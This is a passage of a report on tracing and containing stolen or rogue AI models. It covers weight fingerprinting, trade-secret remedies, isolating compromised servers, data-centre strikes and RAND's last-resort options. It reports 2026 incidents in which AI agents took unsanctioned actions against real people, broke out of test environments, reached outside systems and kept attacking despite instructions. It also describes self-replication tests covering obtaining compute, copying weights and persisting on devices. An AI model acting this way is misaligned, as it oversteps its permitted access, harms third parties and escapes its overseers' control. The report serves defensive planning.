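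An owner can compare a suspect model's weights with the original's without having prepared the original in advance. Further training usually moves each weight only a little, so a modified copy stays much closer to the original than a model trained separately from different random starting values. A thief can disguise the similarity by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the file but not the answers, so a careful comparison uses quantities that reordering doesn't change. The owner again needs the suspect model's file to do this. If the owner can see only the model's answers, they can compare behaviour, such as the mistakes the two models make on difficult questions or the probabilities they give to the next word. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of copying, because developers train on much of the same internet text, and some train on the answers of other companies' models.

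### How many matches are enough

Suppose the owner has planted 20 questions, and an unrelated model gives the planted answer to each with probability 0.001, independently of the others. There are 1,140 ways to choose three questions out of 20, so the chance of exactly three matches is 1,140 × 0.001³ × 0.999¹⁷, or about 1.12 in a million. Four or more matches are much less likely, so an unrelated model would produce three or more about once in a million tests.

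The owner also wants to catch a real copy that has lost some of its planted answers. The table compares four thresholds.

| Matches required | False match with an unrelated model | Copy caught if each answer survives with probability 0.5 | Copy caught if each answer survives with probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 50 | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 2 | 1 in 5,300 | over 99.9% | 93% |
| 3 | 1 in 890,000 | over 99.9% | 79% |
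| 4 | 1 in 210 million | 99.9% | 59% |

Whether three matches is a sensible threshold depends heavily on the assumed 0.001 chance that an unrelated model matches on any one question. If the true chance is 0.01, an unrelated model will match three or more times in about one in 1,000 tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance is below 0.001, the owner would need about 3,000 answers from unrelated models with no matches, for example by asking 150 models all 20 questions.

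The calculation also fails if the questions become public. Other developers may then train on them without noticing, and their models could match all 20 answers without being copies. Somebody could also search a released model for odd answers and falsely claim to have planted them. An owner can guard against suspicion of this by depositing a digest of the questions and answers with an independent party before anyone outside the company has the model.

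### What fingerprints survive

A thief may alter the model to hide its origin or to make it more useful. The usual changes are fine-tuning (further training on new examples), quantization (rounding the weights), pruning (removing weights that matter little) and merging (blending the weights with those of another model). Most researchers report the share of planted questions that still get the planted answer after such changes.

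Quantization, which rounds a model's weights, does little damage to fingerprints. *FPEdit* (2025) reports near-perfect survival, and *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also found that its fingerprints still worked. Most of the marked models in *Prompt2Fingerprint* also kept their fingerprints almost perfectly after fine-tuning on a collection of general instructions and on one of medical conversations.

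Merging is harder for a fingerprint to survive because it dilutes the marked weights with clean ones. When *FPEdit* merged a marked Llama 2 model of 7 billion parameters with its clean chat version, fewer planted answers survived as the clean share rose. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) uses a fingerprint that survives merging better because it spreads one coded message over the model's choices of answer to many questions. The code contains spare information, so the owner can still read the message when some of the answers have changed. This fingerprint remained fully verifiable after merging, while several competing methods lost theirs.

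The best recent results come from *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), which tested three models under 19 conditions each and recognized the marked model in all 57 cases. It also tested distillation, which means training a new model on the marked model's answers. The new model contains none of the original weights, and in every test, five other methods failed to recognize it. The paper's fingerprint carried over to the new model even when only 5 percent of the training examples came from the subject area that carries the mark.

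There is much less evidence on false accusations. *The Shape of Ownership* wrongly identified none of three clean models, but a method with a false positive rate as high as 63 percent would still have a 5 percent chance of passing that test. *FPEdit* reports no false positives among the models it checked. An owner who wants to accuse a competitor in public or in court would need to test far more clean models, including close relatives of the stolen one.

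All these figures come from researchers testing their own methods, often on small models. The distillation test used a model with 3 billion parameters, about 1/350 as many as Mistral Large 4. Most of the tests also assume that the thief changes the weights in standard ways and then lets the model answer every question without interference. *iSeal* (2025) considers a thief who tries to work out the fingerprint and remove it, and makes the trigger depend on a secret key. But the trigger is not ordinary language, so a suspicious operator could probably filter it out.

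### Copies that nobody else can question

These methods all need either the model file or the model's answers. Someone who runs a stolen model on their own servers, for their own staff, gives the owner neither. An intelligence agency could use such a model for years to find software flaws, and the owner would have nothing to test, however robust the model's fingerprint.

The owner then has to rely on ordinary investigation, such as logs of the original intrusion, informants, intercepted messages, or a rival whose abilities improve suspiciously fast. A stolen model that is kept secret may also leave public traces. If a laboratory used its answers to train a model that it sold, a fingerprint that survives distillation might show up in the product. Even then, the owner would have to show that the answers did not come from ordinary paid access, because distillation can copy a model's capabilities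 without any theft of weights. American agencies warned in September 2026 that six Chinese firms had extracted capabilities from American models this way on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

### What happened after LLaMA and Miqu leaked

In both leaks that RAND counted, the copies were public. One was of LLaMA, a language model that Meta offered to selected researchers in February 2023. About a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and CyberScoop reported that the model was soon easily available through several torrents. A torrent lets users download a file from one another, so no central host can remove it. Nobody needed a fingerprint to identify the copies, because the people sharing them said they were LLaMA.

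On 20 March Meta (2023) sent GitHub, a site for sharing code, a copyright notice about llama-dl, a project that helped people download the weights. GitHub applied the notice to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories in total. Vice reported that the head of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, had also cautioned users against uploading the weights. GitHub was willing to comply and the notice worked quickly, but it only removed a convenient way to find the weights and could not affect copies that people already had. In June two American senators still complained that the model had become "available to anyone, anywhere in the world" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta*, 2023). The next month Meta released the model's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download, which left much less reason to pursue copies of the original.

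The leaked Mistral model carried a watermark, though it is unclear whether anyone needed it to trace the leak. In January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu, and a link spread on 4chan. The Decoder reported that users' early tests found it at least as good as Mistral's strongest open model, and that many suspected Mistral had made it. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old model, according to VentureBeat. If a company gives each customer a differently marked copy, the mark shows which customer's copy leaked. Mensch did not say whether Mistral had done this or how it had traced the leak.

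Mistral does not seem to have demanded that the copy be taken down. A thread on the leaked upload's page is titled *Might consider attribution*, and press reports at the time attributed the thread to Mensch. The model was old and Mistral had already given it to customers, so a polite request for credit may have been more useful than a takedown that would only draw attention to the file.

### Known thefts up to December 2026

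As of early December 2026, no intruder had been publicly confirmed to have stolen the weights of a leading laboratory's most capable model. LLaMA's weights leaked after they were released to researchers, and a customer's employee leaked Miqu's. The intruders who reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 reportedly gained use of the model, which is different from copying its weights.

Breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses, came closer. According to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), the company said a breach in early October 2026 affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" of a limited set of customers. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a report on a Chinese technology site, says the data included unfinished model weights. On 24 October, intruders, possibly the same group,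 reached the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes the attackers in the first breach as a well-known criminal group interested in money. Such groups mostly look for credentials that let them resell access to models, so these attackers may not have wanted the weights.

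The lack of a confirmed theft is only modestly reassuring, since a company may not notice that its weights were copied or may keep quiet about it. In October 2026 American agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of hiding a recording device in a conference room. OpenAI had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, according to Lebanon24, which retells a report by Vox. Former staff told reporters that the company's controls had been lax for years (The Indian Express, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*). Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, has asked five American AI companies for data on every known attempt by China or other adversaries to access their weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*). If the companies answer publicly, outsiders will be better able to judge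 how often such attempts happen.

### What a court can order

Trade-secret law fits stolen weights best. It protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, whether a person or a machine produced it. Under the American Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a federal court can forbid someone to use or pass on the weights and award damages, which it may triple if the theft was wilful and malicious. The closest legal remedy to recovering a copy is seizure. In extraordinary circumstances, the court can have officers seize a drive or server before the holder hears of the case, to stop the secret from spreading. In the European Union, a 2016 directive lets courts order the destruction of electronic files that contain a trade secret.

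The owner can sue the thief and anyone who acquired or used the weights when they knew, or should have known, that the weights were stolen. A cloud company or customer may be innocent at first, but will find it hard to claim ignorance after the owner sends a letter with good fingerprint evidence. The owner's protection weakens once the weights have spread widely online. The thief still owes damages, but a court is unlikely to treat the weights as secret in claims against thousands of strangers who downloaded them from a public site.

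Copyright law would be more useful against those strangers, since it doesn't require secrecy. A court can order infringers to stop and to destroy their copies. American law also encourages hosts to remove material after a notice like Meta's, because a host that acts promptly avoids liability. But the law is unsettled on whether copyright covers weights at all. American copyright requires a human author, and an automatic process sets the weights' values, although developers choose the data and the design. Meta asserted its copyright in the notice, but GitHub's compliance did not establish that the claim was valid. An uploader can also dispute a notice, and the host may then restore the material unless the claimant goes to court.

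A lawsuit can help an owner get access to the suspect weights. If a company's public service gives the expected answers to several questions the owner planted in the model, that may be enough to start a case. The court can then order the company to let an independent expert examine the weights. Finding a watermark in them, or comparing them directly with the original, gives much stronger evidence than a handful of answers.

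All of this requires a defendant the court can reach. The American statute covers some conduct abroad, such as when part of the theft took place in the United States, but a judgment against a foreign laboratory has little effect unless the laboratory has American assets or its own country's courts will enforce it. Foreign governments are mostly immune from such suits. Prosecutors can charge the people involved, who then risk arrest if they travel. A defendant who deletes the weights under a court order may still have a copy on another drive, and an expert who inspects every machine named in the order cannot show that no other copy exists.

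## Whether a compromised system can be isolated

An owner who cannot get a copy deleted may still be able to cut it off from what it needs. Isolation is the mildest response available. Staff can reconnect a server after a false alarm, but they cannot restore an erased key or a burnt-out chip, so they can disconnect a server on much weaker evidence than they would need to erase keys or destroy chips. Disconnecting a machine also preserves traces of what the intruder did, and owners can do it in their own data centre without using force. How much isolation achieves depends mostly on who has the machine and how many machines there are.

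### A machine the owner still holds

Suppose an AI company suspects that an intruder, or one of its own models, controls a server in its data centre. A sensible order for cutting it off starts with the connection that can do irreversible harm soonest:

1. **Outbound traffic.** Nobody can call back weights that have left. Staff should block the traffic at a switch or firewall outside the server, because the intruder may control every setting inside it.
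2. **Management access.** The management controller often has its own network connection, through which an intruder could undo the other steps. Cutting it also ends the owner's remote control, so somebody should be at the rack by then.
3. **Links to other machines.** Through shared storage or the cluster's internal network, an intruder can move to a server that still has a way out. Cutting these links stops any job that runs across the cluster.
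4. **Power.** Switching off stops everything the server is doing, but it destroys evidence, so it normally comes last.

If several servers may be compromised, it is quicker to disconnect the whole group from other networks than to isolate each server. The *#StopRansomware Guide* (2023), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, advises taking the network offline at the switch in such cases. It also recommends coordinating by phone, because the intruder may be reading the staff's messages.

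Investigators sometimes want to leave an intruder connected for a while to learn more. NIST warned in its 2012 guide to incident handling that this is dangerous. The danger is greater with model weights, which an intruder can steal within minutes. NIST also warned that a malicious program may detect that a machine has been disconnected and start wiping its drive, so disconnection does not always preserve the data.

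#### Leaving the power on or switching off

A running server's memory may show which programs the intruder started, which connections were open and which keys were in use. Some malicious software exists only in memory. CISA and its partners therefore recommend switching a machine off only if staff cannot disconnect it any other way.

The same memory may hold the decrypted weights and the keys to the drives. As long as the server stays in a guarded room with its network cables unplugged, the owner can leave it running and copy the memory for evidence. If soldiers or thieves are about to take the server, protecting the secrets matters more than preserving the evidence, and staff should erase the keys and cut the power.

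Copying the 1,128 gigabytes of accelerator memory in an AI server with eight H200s takes about 19 minutes at 1 gigabyte per second. Most of that memory is likely to hold the weights, so the investigators would have another copy to guard. Confidential computing may also stop them from reading the part they most want to see. An owner who continuously sends detailed logs to a separate machine loses less evidence by switching the server off.

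Somebody also needs the authority to do all this at any hour. Under NIST's current guidance, revised in April 2025, an organisation should decide beforehand which roles may confiscate, disconnect or shut down equipment. For an AI company, that means naming a person on every shift who may stop a training run worth millions of dollars without asking first. If the company rents space, the host controls the cables and the company controls the software, so their contract has to set out what each may disconnect or shut down.

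### Agents that reached outside systems in 2026

Several AI developers and testers discovered in 2026 that their systems were less isolated than they had thought. The best-documented case is from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

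AISI responded quickly, terminating every run and isolating the machines within an hour of the alert. The agents were not stealing weights, but an hour on a 10-gigabit link is enough to copy Mistral Large 4 four times. A cap of 1 megabyte per second would limit an hour's transfer to 3.6 gigabytes, about a third of one percent of the weights. However, the agents had been misbehaving since 25 July, and three days at the capped rate would be enough to copy about 260 gigabytes, a quarter of the model. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, so general security monitoring caught the activity afterwards.

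Disconnecting the machines did not remove what the agents had left elsewhere. AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up, and some agents had already found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The most serious attempt was to get malicious code into a public software project, and it failed because a human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said several cases came close to causing it.

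AISI stresses that no agent escaped its test environment, since the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. The other incidents had different causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists three of them:

- In July, agents broke out of one of OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests and into Hugging Face.
- Claude models reached the systems of three organisations because someone had misconfigured an outside company's test environment and left it connected to the internet.
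- In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files.

Of these, the Hugging Face case is the clearest example of a barrier failing. In the Claude case and AISI's own, the connection was open, by mistake or on purpose. A company that wants to isolate a suspect machine should therefore first check that it is actually disconnected.

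Telling a model to stay inside a boundary is a poor substitute for isolating it. In an AISI simulation, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unsanctioned attack in 29.2 percent of runs when the filters that normally block such behaviour were switched off. It still did so occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit it to the local environment. In a later analysis of the July incident, researchers repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but its rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

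All of this comes from tests, often with safeguards disabled, so it gives little idea of how often models would do the same in ordinary use. AISI is adding finer network controls and live monitoring. It expects that isolated test environments and monitoring may become less reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### A server in a thief's hands

Once a thief has the server, the owner no longer controls its cables. Other parties can still refuse to supply the thief if they know who it is.

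| What others can withhold | Who can withhold it | Effect on one stolen server |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Internet providers and data centre hosts | The thief cannot sell access over that line, but the model still runs |
| Cloud accounts and credentials | The owner and its cloud companies | The server cannot reach the owner's other data or get new keys |
| Software updates | Chip makers and software companies | Known flaws stay open and some newer models may not run |
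| Spare parts and repairs | Manufacturers and dealers | None until something breaks |
| Links to a larger cluster | Hosts and sellers of network equipment | The thief cannot train a large new model |

Revoking the credentials is urgent, but the other refusals have much less effect. If the thief can read the weights, the server needs only electricity and cooling to run the model. At 1,000 tokens per second, a modest rate for eight modern accelerators serving many requests at once, it would produce 86 million tokens a day, or roughly 65 million English words. That is more than enough for a gang to write fraudulent messages or look for software flaws.

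The thief can also change the model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) notes that people can quickly and cheaply remove the safeguards from open models. Someone with stolen weights can do the same, and such small adjustments do not need a large cluster.

A lack of spare parts would eventually stop the server, but that could take years. Meta reported 220 interruptions from faulty accelerators or their memory during 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 accelerators. At that rate, a server with eight accelerators would have one such fault about every 500 days. The model with 675 billion parameters described earlier needs only five H200s, so a server with eight could lose three and still hold it. Even if every fault were permanent, losing three would take nearly five years on average. Fans, power supplies and the main board can also fail, though a thief can buy some of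 those parts second-hand.

Withholding outside support works better against a thief who wants to sell access or build a bigger system. Selling access requires a steady internet connection, which a provider can trace and cut, and training requires thousands of accelerators in a building with enough power. But a state that has smuggled in whole clusters can supply its own network, building and technicians. Against a single hidden server, withholding would probably work quickly only if it denied something the chip itself needs, such as renewal of an expiring authorization.

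### Whether a model could spread by itself

Isolation becomes much harder when copies of a model run on many machines with different owners. A human thief could arrange this, and researchers test whether a model could do it alone. AISI uses RepliBench, a set of 20 tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet. They cover obtaining the weights and computing power, copying the model onto new machines, and staying on them.

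On 11 of the tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. They were best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves and keep their access. AISI does not seem to have published newer figures.

AISI judged the models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete every step in sequence without anyone noticing. A model with a 60 percent chance at each of four independent steps would complete all four 13 percent of the time, even if nobody was looking for it. AISI also had no evidence at that point that models were trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

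In the more recent *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether small models could spread across cheap internet-connected devices such as television boxes. One model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model, completed the whole process in simplified tests, as did stronger models. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match these models by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

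No single company could shut such a network down, but it would grow slowly, doubling over days. If it doubled every three days and nothing stopped it, one device would become about a thousand in a month and a million in two. To offset that growth, defenders would have to clean about a fifth of the infected devices every day and prevent reinfection. Most of those devices would belong to people who don't know they are infected.

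Outside experts took the possibility seriously but were less impressed by the demonstration. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied such networks for two decades, told Engadget that the test network was emulated and its security flaw was trivial (*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*). He expects AI to make this kind of attack cheaper rather than create a new kind. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", as quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) points out that the experiments also did not show a model spreading through commercial data centres. The largest models need data-centre hardware, so a stolen frontier model would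 still depend on relatively few buildings that somebody could disconnect.

### Three last resorts

If copies of a dangerous model had already spread around the world, a government might consider global measures. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, told Vox that people propose "wild options" without asking whether they would work (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026). He examined three of them for RAND in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), which assumes an AI that has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. He considers only options with potentially global reach that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He therefore leaves out local steps, such as cutting the power to a data centre, though he thinks they would probably be critical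 parts of any wider strategy.

#### Specialized AI

One option is to release other AI programs against the copies. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", which would spread from computer to computer and use up the capacity the rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI, which would find the copies and delete them. Both would have to be good at breaking into computers and keep up as the rogue AI adapts.

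The hunter also has to stay under human control, and Vermeer doubts that it can be both controllable and strong enough to defeat the rogue AI. The hunter's main advantage is that governments could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI has to take computing power wherever it can find it. The vermin would take capacity from the owners of infected machines and might be hard to remove afterwards. A built-in kill switch would make them easier to remove, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options, though nobody has built them and they could get out of control themselves.

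#### A global internet shutdown

A shutdown would keep the copies from spreading further or coordinating with one another. It would not delete any of them, and people would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Interfering with the routing system**, which directs data between networks. Washington would need control of nearly all the largest network operators at the same moment, and most of them are probably outside the United States.
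- **Shutting down the root of the domain name system**, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that run it are American, so this looks more feasible. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would go on working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables.** There are more than 1,000 active exchange points and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the busiest would disrupt most traffic, but private lines and satellites would carry some of the rest.

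The damage would be enormous, because payments, emergency services, traffic control and many industrial systems depend on the internet. People need domain names far more than a capable AI does, so disabling them, the most feasible of the three methods, might well hurt people more than the AI.

#### A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse

The most extreme option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. Vermeer finds that this could make sense only if the pulse disabled enough of the hardware, there were enough weapons, the attack harmed the AI more than humanity, and other nuclear powers did not launch their own weapons.

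It is highly uncertain whether the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion would disable the AI's computers. A metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may be well shielded. Nobody can find out how well without setting off a real pulse. One explosion would produce a strong field over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The power grid is probably more vulnerable than the computers. Losing it would deprive the AI of electricity, but would also cripple hospitals, water supplies and any human effort to fight back. The launches would look exactly like a nuclear first strike to other governments.

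Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing such a crisis and planning joint responses in advance. If the targets are known, he prefers cutting the power to a data centre or a region. His study is a preliminary analysis by one researcher, and it assumes an extremely capable opponent, which makes every option look worse. A less capable model that cannot find new routes or repair its own network might be much easier to contain.

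### RAND's exercise on a rogue AI attack

Even a government with better tools would first have to identify the threat. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times in 2025, with 50 participants in all. The participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second round, set a week later, the participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

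The participants' choices depended mainly on whom they blamed. If they thought China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it, for instance around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Smith and colleagues call these responses incompatible, and a government that wrongly blamed China could start a confrontation with the country whose help it needed most.

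Participants identified only a few "no-regret" responses, which they considered right whoever was responsible. These included isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. This supports the argument that isolation suits the first uncertain hours, when nobody can yet justify a strike or a countermeasure.

Participants were much less confident that the government could carry it out. They did not know which systems to unplug first, which companies to call, or what else would stop working. In one run, they pointed out that the AI might already control the telephone and data networks they would need to give the orders. They wanted backup communications and a detailed plan before any crisis, and thought the United States had neither the plan nor the means to execute one. Two thirds of the participants were analysts rather than current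 or former officials, but seven people across the four groups held or had held senior government posts.

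## How much time the destruction of hardware buys

A government that cannot get a dangerous AI system disconnected may consider bombing the data centre. Whether that is worth the risk depends largely on how long the other side would need to recover, and the same is true of the threats that MAIM relies on. Two wars damaged large data centres in 2026, and the owners have published some details of the recovery. The only evidence on recovery from an attack on a whole country's AI hardware is a model.

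### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three data centres belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. They hit two in the United Arab Emirates directly, and a nearby explosion damaged the third, in Bahrain. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

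AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, separate sites within 100 km of one another. If one fails, the others are supposed to take over. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the UAE, which was more than the design allowed for. Mike Chapple of the University of Notre Dame says in *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) that losing several data centres at once can leave too little capacity for all the work.

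The failures affected basic services: rented virtual servers (EC2), file storage (S3), two kinds of database (DynamoDB and RDS) and Lambda, which runs short programs on demand. Three large UAE banks and the delivery app Careem reported disruptions.

AWS told customers to move their work to other regions, and those with remote backups could restart in Europe, Asia or the United States. But some banks, hospitals and government agencies must by law keep their data in the country. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that they had to put up with the outage.

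Repair took much longer than the first reports suggested. On 3 March AWS said its recovery work in the UAE was making progress. On 30 April it expected restoration there to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). It still listed 37 services as disrupted and had stopped billing customers in the UAE region. In April AWS's Bahrain region also lost a second zone, which took that whole region offline.

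On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no completion date, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. In late October, nearly eight months after the first strikes, AWS was still out of service in Bahrain and parts of the UAE.

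Eight months is an unreliable estimate of how long a state would need to rebuild an AI cluster. AWS has not published how many accelerators it lost, if any. It was repairing commercial sites in a war zone after most of the customers had left, and a government that badly wanted its cluster back would probably work faster. On the other hand, advanced accelerators are harder to buy than ordinary servers.

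A large training run is harder to move to another data centre than a bank's systems, which need only a small part of one. The training run needs tens of thousands of closely connected accelerators, and few sites have that many to spare. But developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which training can resume. If a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere, they would lose computing capacity and perhaps some hours of work in an attack, but not the model.

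### The strikes on Yandex

Within one week in October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Two of them housed the supercomputers on which Yandex trains its language models. Ukraine was retaliating for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Those strikes have continued, and on 2 December Russia's defence ministry claimed to have hit one in Dnipro.

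Outside observers at first assumed that the damage was severe. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* rated the machines' chances of survival as low. Four specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) were convinced that Yandex's computing capacity had been seriously damaged. The article estimated that cleaning could take months and replacing NVIDIA chips years. The headline of an Associated Press report published by Fortune on 22 October, *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), repeated this view.

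Four days later Yandex announced that all three supercomputers were undamaged and that it had moved them to new sites, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex still had to bring them back online, so it lost at least some weeks of training. The company has an obvious interest in playing down its losses, but if the announcement is true, drones can shut down a data centre and start a large fire without destroying the accelerators inside, and an attacker watching from outside may not know whether they survived.

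Yandex's ordinary services recovered faster than Amazon's. On 29 October, three weeks after the first strike, Yandex reported that the key functions of all its services were available again. In November it said it had restored access to 97.16 percent of the data in its cloud. The other 2.84 percent, which belonged to customers without backups on the platform, was permanently lost (Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026)). By then it had also opened a new zone at an undisclosed location, with a limited range of services. Experts who spoke to the newspaper Kommersant estimated that replacing the damaged equipment would take longer, about six months.

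Yandex could recover quickly in part because half its data centres were still working. Maryana Lazaricheva, an analyst at T-Investments, warned in *Ukraine hits second major tech site, expanding range of targets inside Russia* (2026) that the company would no longer be able to shift work between sites if the attacks continued.

The Yandex machines are small by current standards. The most powerful, Chervonenkis, is built from A100 accelerators and performs 21.53 quadrillion high-precision operations per second. One A100 performs at most 19.5 trillion, so the machine must have at least 1,100 of them. The largest AI clusters have more than 100,000 newer accelerators. Sanctions also prevent Yandex from legally buying replacements, whereas an American company that lost 1,100 accelerators could order more.

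### A model of strikes on a whole country

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how far attacks on computing hardware would delay an American or Chinese attempt to build superintelligence. It works in four steps:

1. It sets a target, the amount of effective compute needed to train a model of a given ability. Effective compute combines the hardware with the efficiency of the methods. If a new method gets the same result from half the computation, every existing chip counts double.
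2. It forecasts how much hardware each country will have, using a projection of global growth and data on large clusters from the research institute Epoch AI. It puts China's share of the world total at about 14 percent now and 9 percent by the time of the attack.
3. It estimates how quickly AI methods improve. More hardware means more experiments and faster improvement.
4. It removes the destroyed hardware, runs the forecast again and measures how much later the country reaches the target.

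The model covers three scenarios.

| Scenario | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or the factories that make and package advanced chips | Very little delay from hitting data centres. Hitting factories gives a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both | A similar peak delay, but the attack stays effective for longer |
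| Maximal | Both, followed by 90 percent of all new computing capacity each month | The longest delay |

In all three, an attack in the last year before superintelligence delays it by at most three years. Over a wider range of attack dates, the model's results suggest that an extensive attack would cause a delay of roughly one to five years.

#### Why a 90 percent loss fades

Attacking data centres has a surprisingly small effect in the model, even though the modelled losses reach 90 percent of a country's computing capacity. This is because most of the hardware a growing country will use in a few years does not exist yet, so an attacker cannot destroy it.

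As a simplified example, suppose a country has 100 units of computing capacity and plans to double its stock every year. An attack leaves it with 10 units, but it keeps installing new hardware as planned. During the next year it adds 100 units and reaches 110 instead of 200. Without the attack it would have passed 110 in less than two months, so it is about ten months behind schedule. In the second year it adds 200 units and reaches 310 instead of 400, which leaves it only about four months behind.

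The table gives the same calculation for three rates of growth.

| Time since a 90 percent loss | Stock grows 25 percent a year | Stock doubles each year | Stock triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years behind | 3.3 years behind | 2.1 years behind |
| 1 year | 5.7 years behind | 10 months behind | 4 months behind |
| 2 years | 3.8 years behind | 4 months behind | 1 month behind |
| 3 years | 2.8 years behind | 2 months behind | Less than 2 weeks behind |

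These figures describe only the stock of hardware. Unlike the strike model, they leave out the research that the country could not do in the meantime. But they show why an attacker who wants a lasting effect has to stop new hardware from arriving, by destroying chip factories or attacking repeatedly.

#### Pooling what is left

The country under attack can also reduce the delay by reallocating its remaining hardware. In the strike model, a medium attack causes almost no delay if the government takes 90 percent of the surviving capacity, and of everything built afterwards, and gives it to the leading AI company for research alone.

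Pooling the surviving hardware helps so much because the leading company normally has only part of the country's hardware and uses some of that to serve customers. The model assumes that serving customers had taken up 37 percent of such a company's capacity, so a company with 20 percent of the national total would have had 12.6 percent left for research. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's hardware and the government pools 90 percent of the rest, the company has 9 percent of the old total, so the leading project has lost less than a third of its hardware.

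A weaker attack could even leave the leading project with more hardware than before. For example, if China blockaded Taiwan to slow down American AI, the blockade might frighten the US government into pooling the country's hardware and so speed up the leading American project.

#### Dozens of targets

The model's conservative estimate is that a delay of several years would require strikes on several dozen sites. Many would be in a nuclear-armed country, which makes the risk of escalation much greater than for a single raid. Such an attack would be especially difficult for China, because it would have more targets to reach and less ability to strike far from home. China also depends heavily on imported NVIDIA accelerators, so attacking the factories that supply the United States would damage its own AI industry.

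### What the three-year limit depends on

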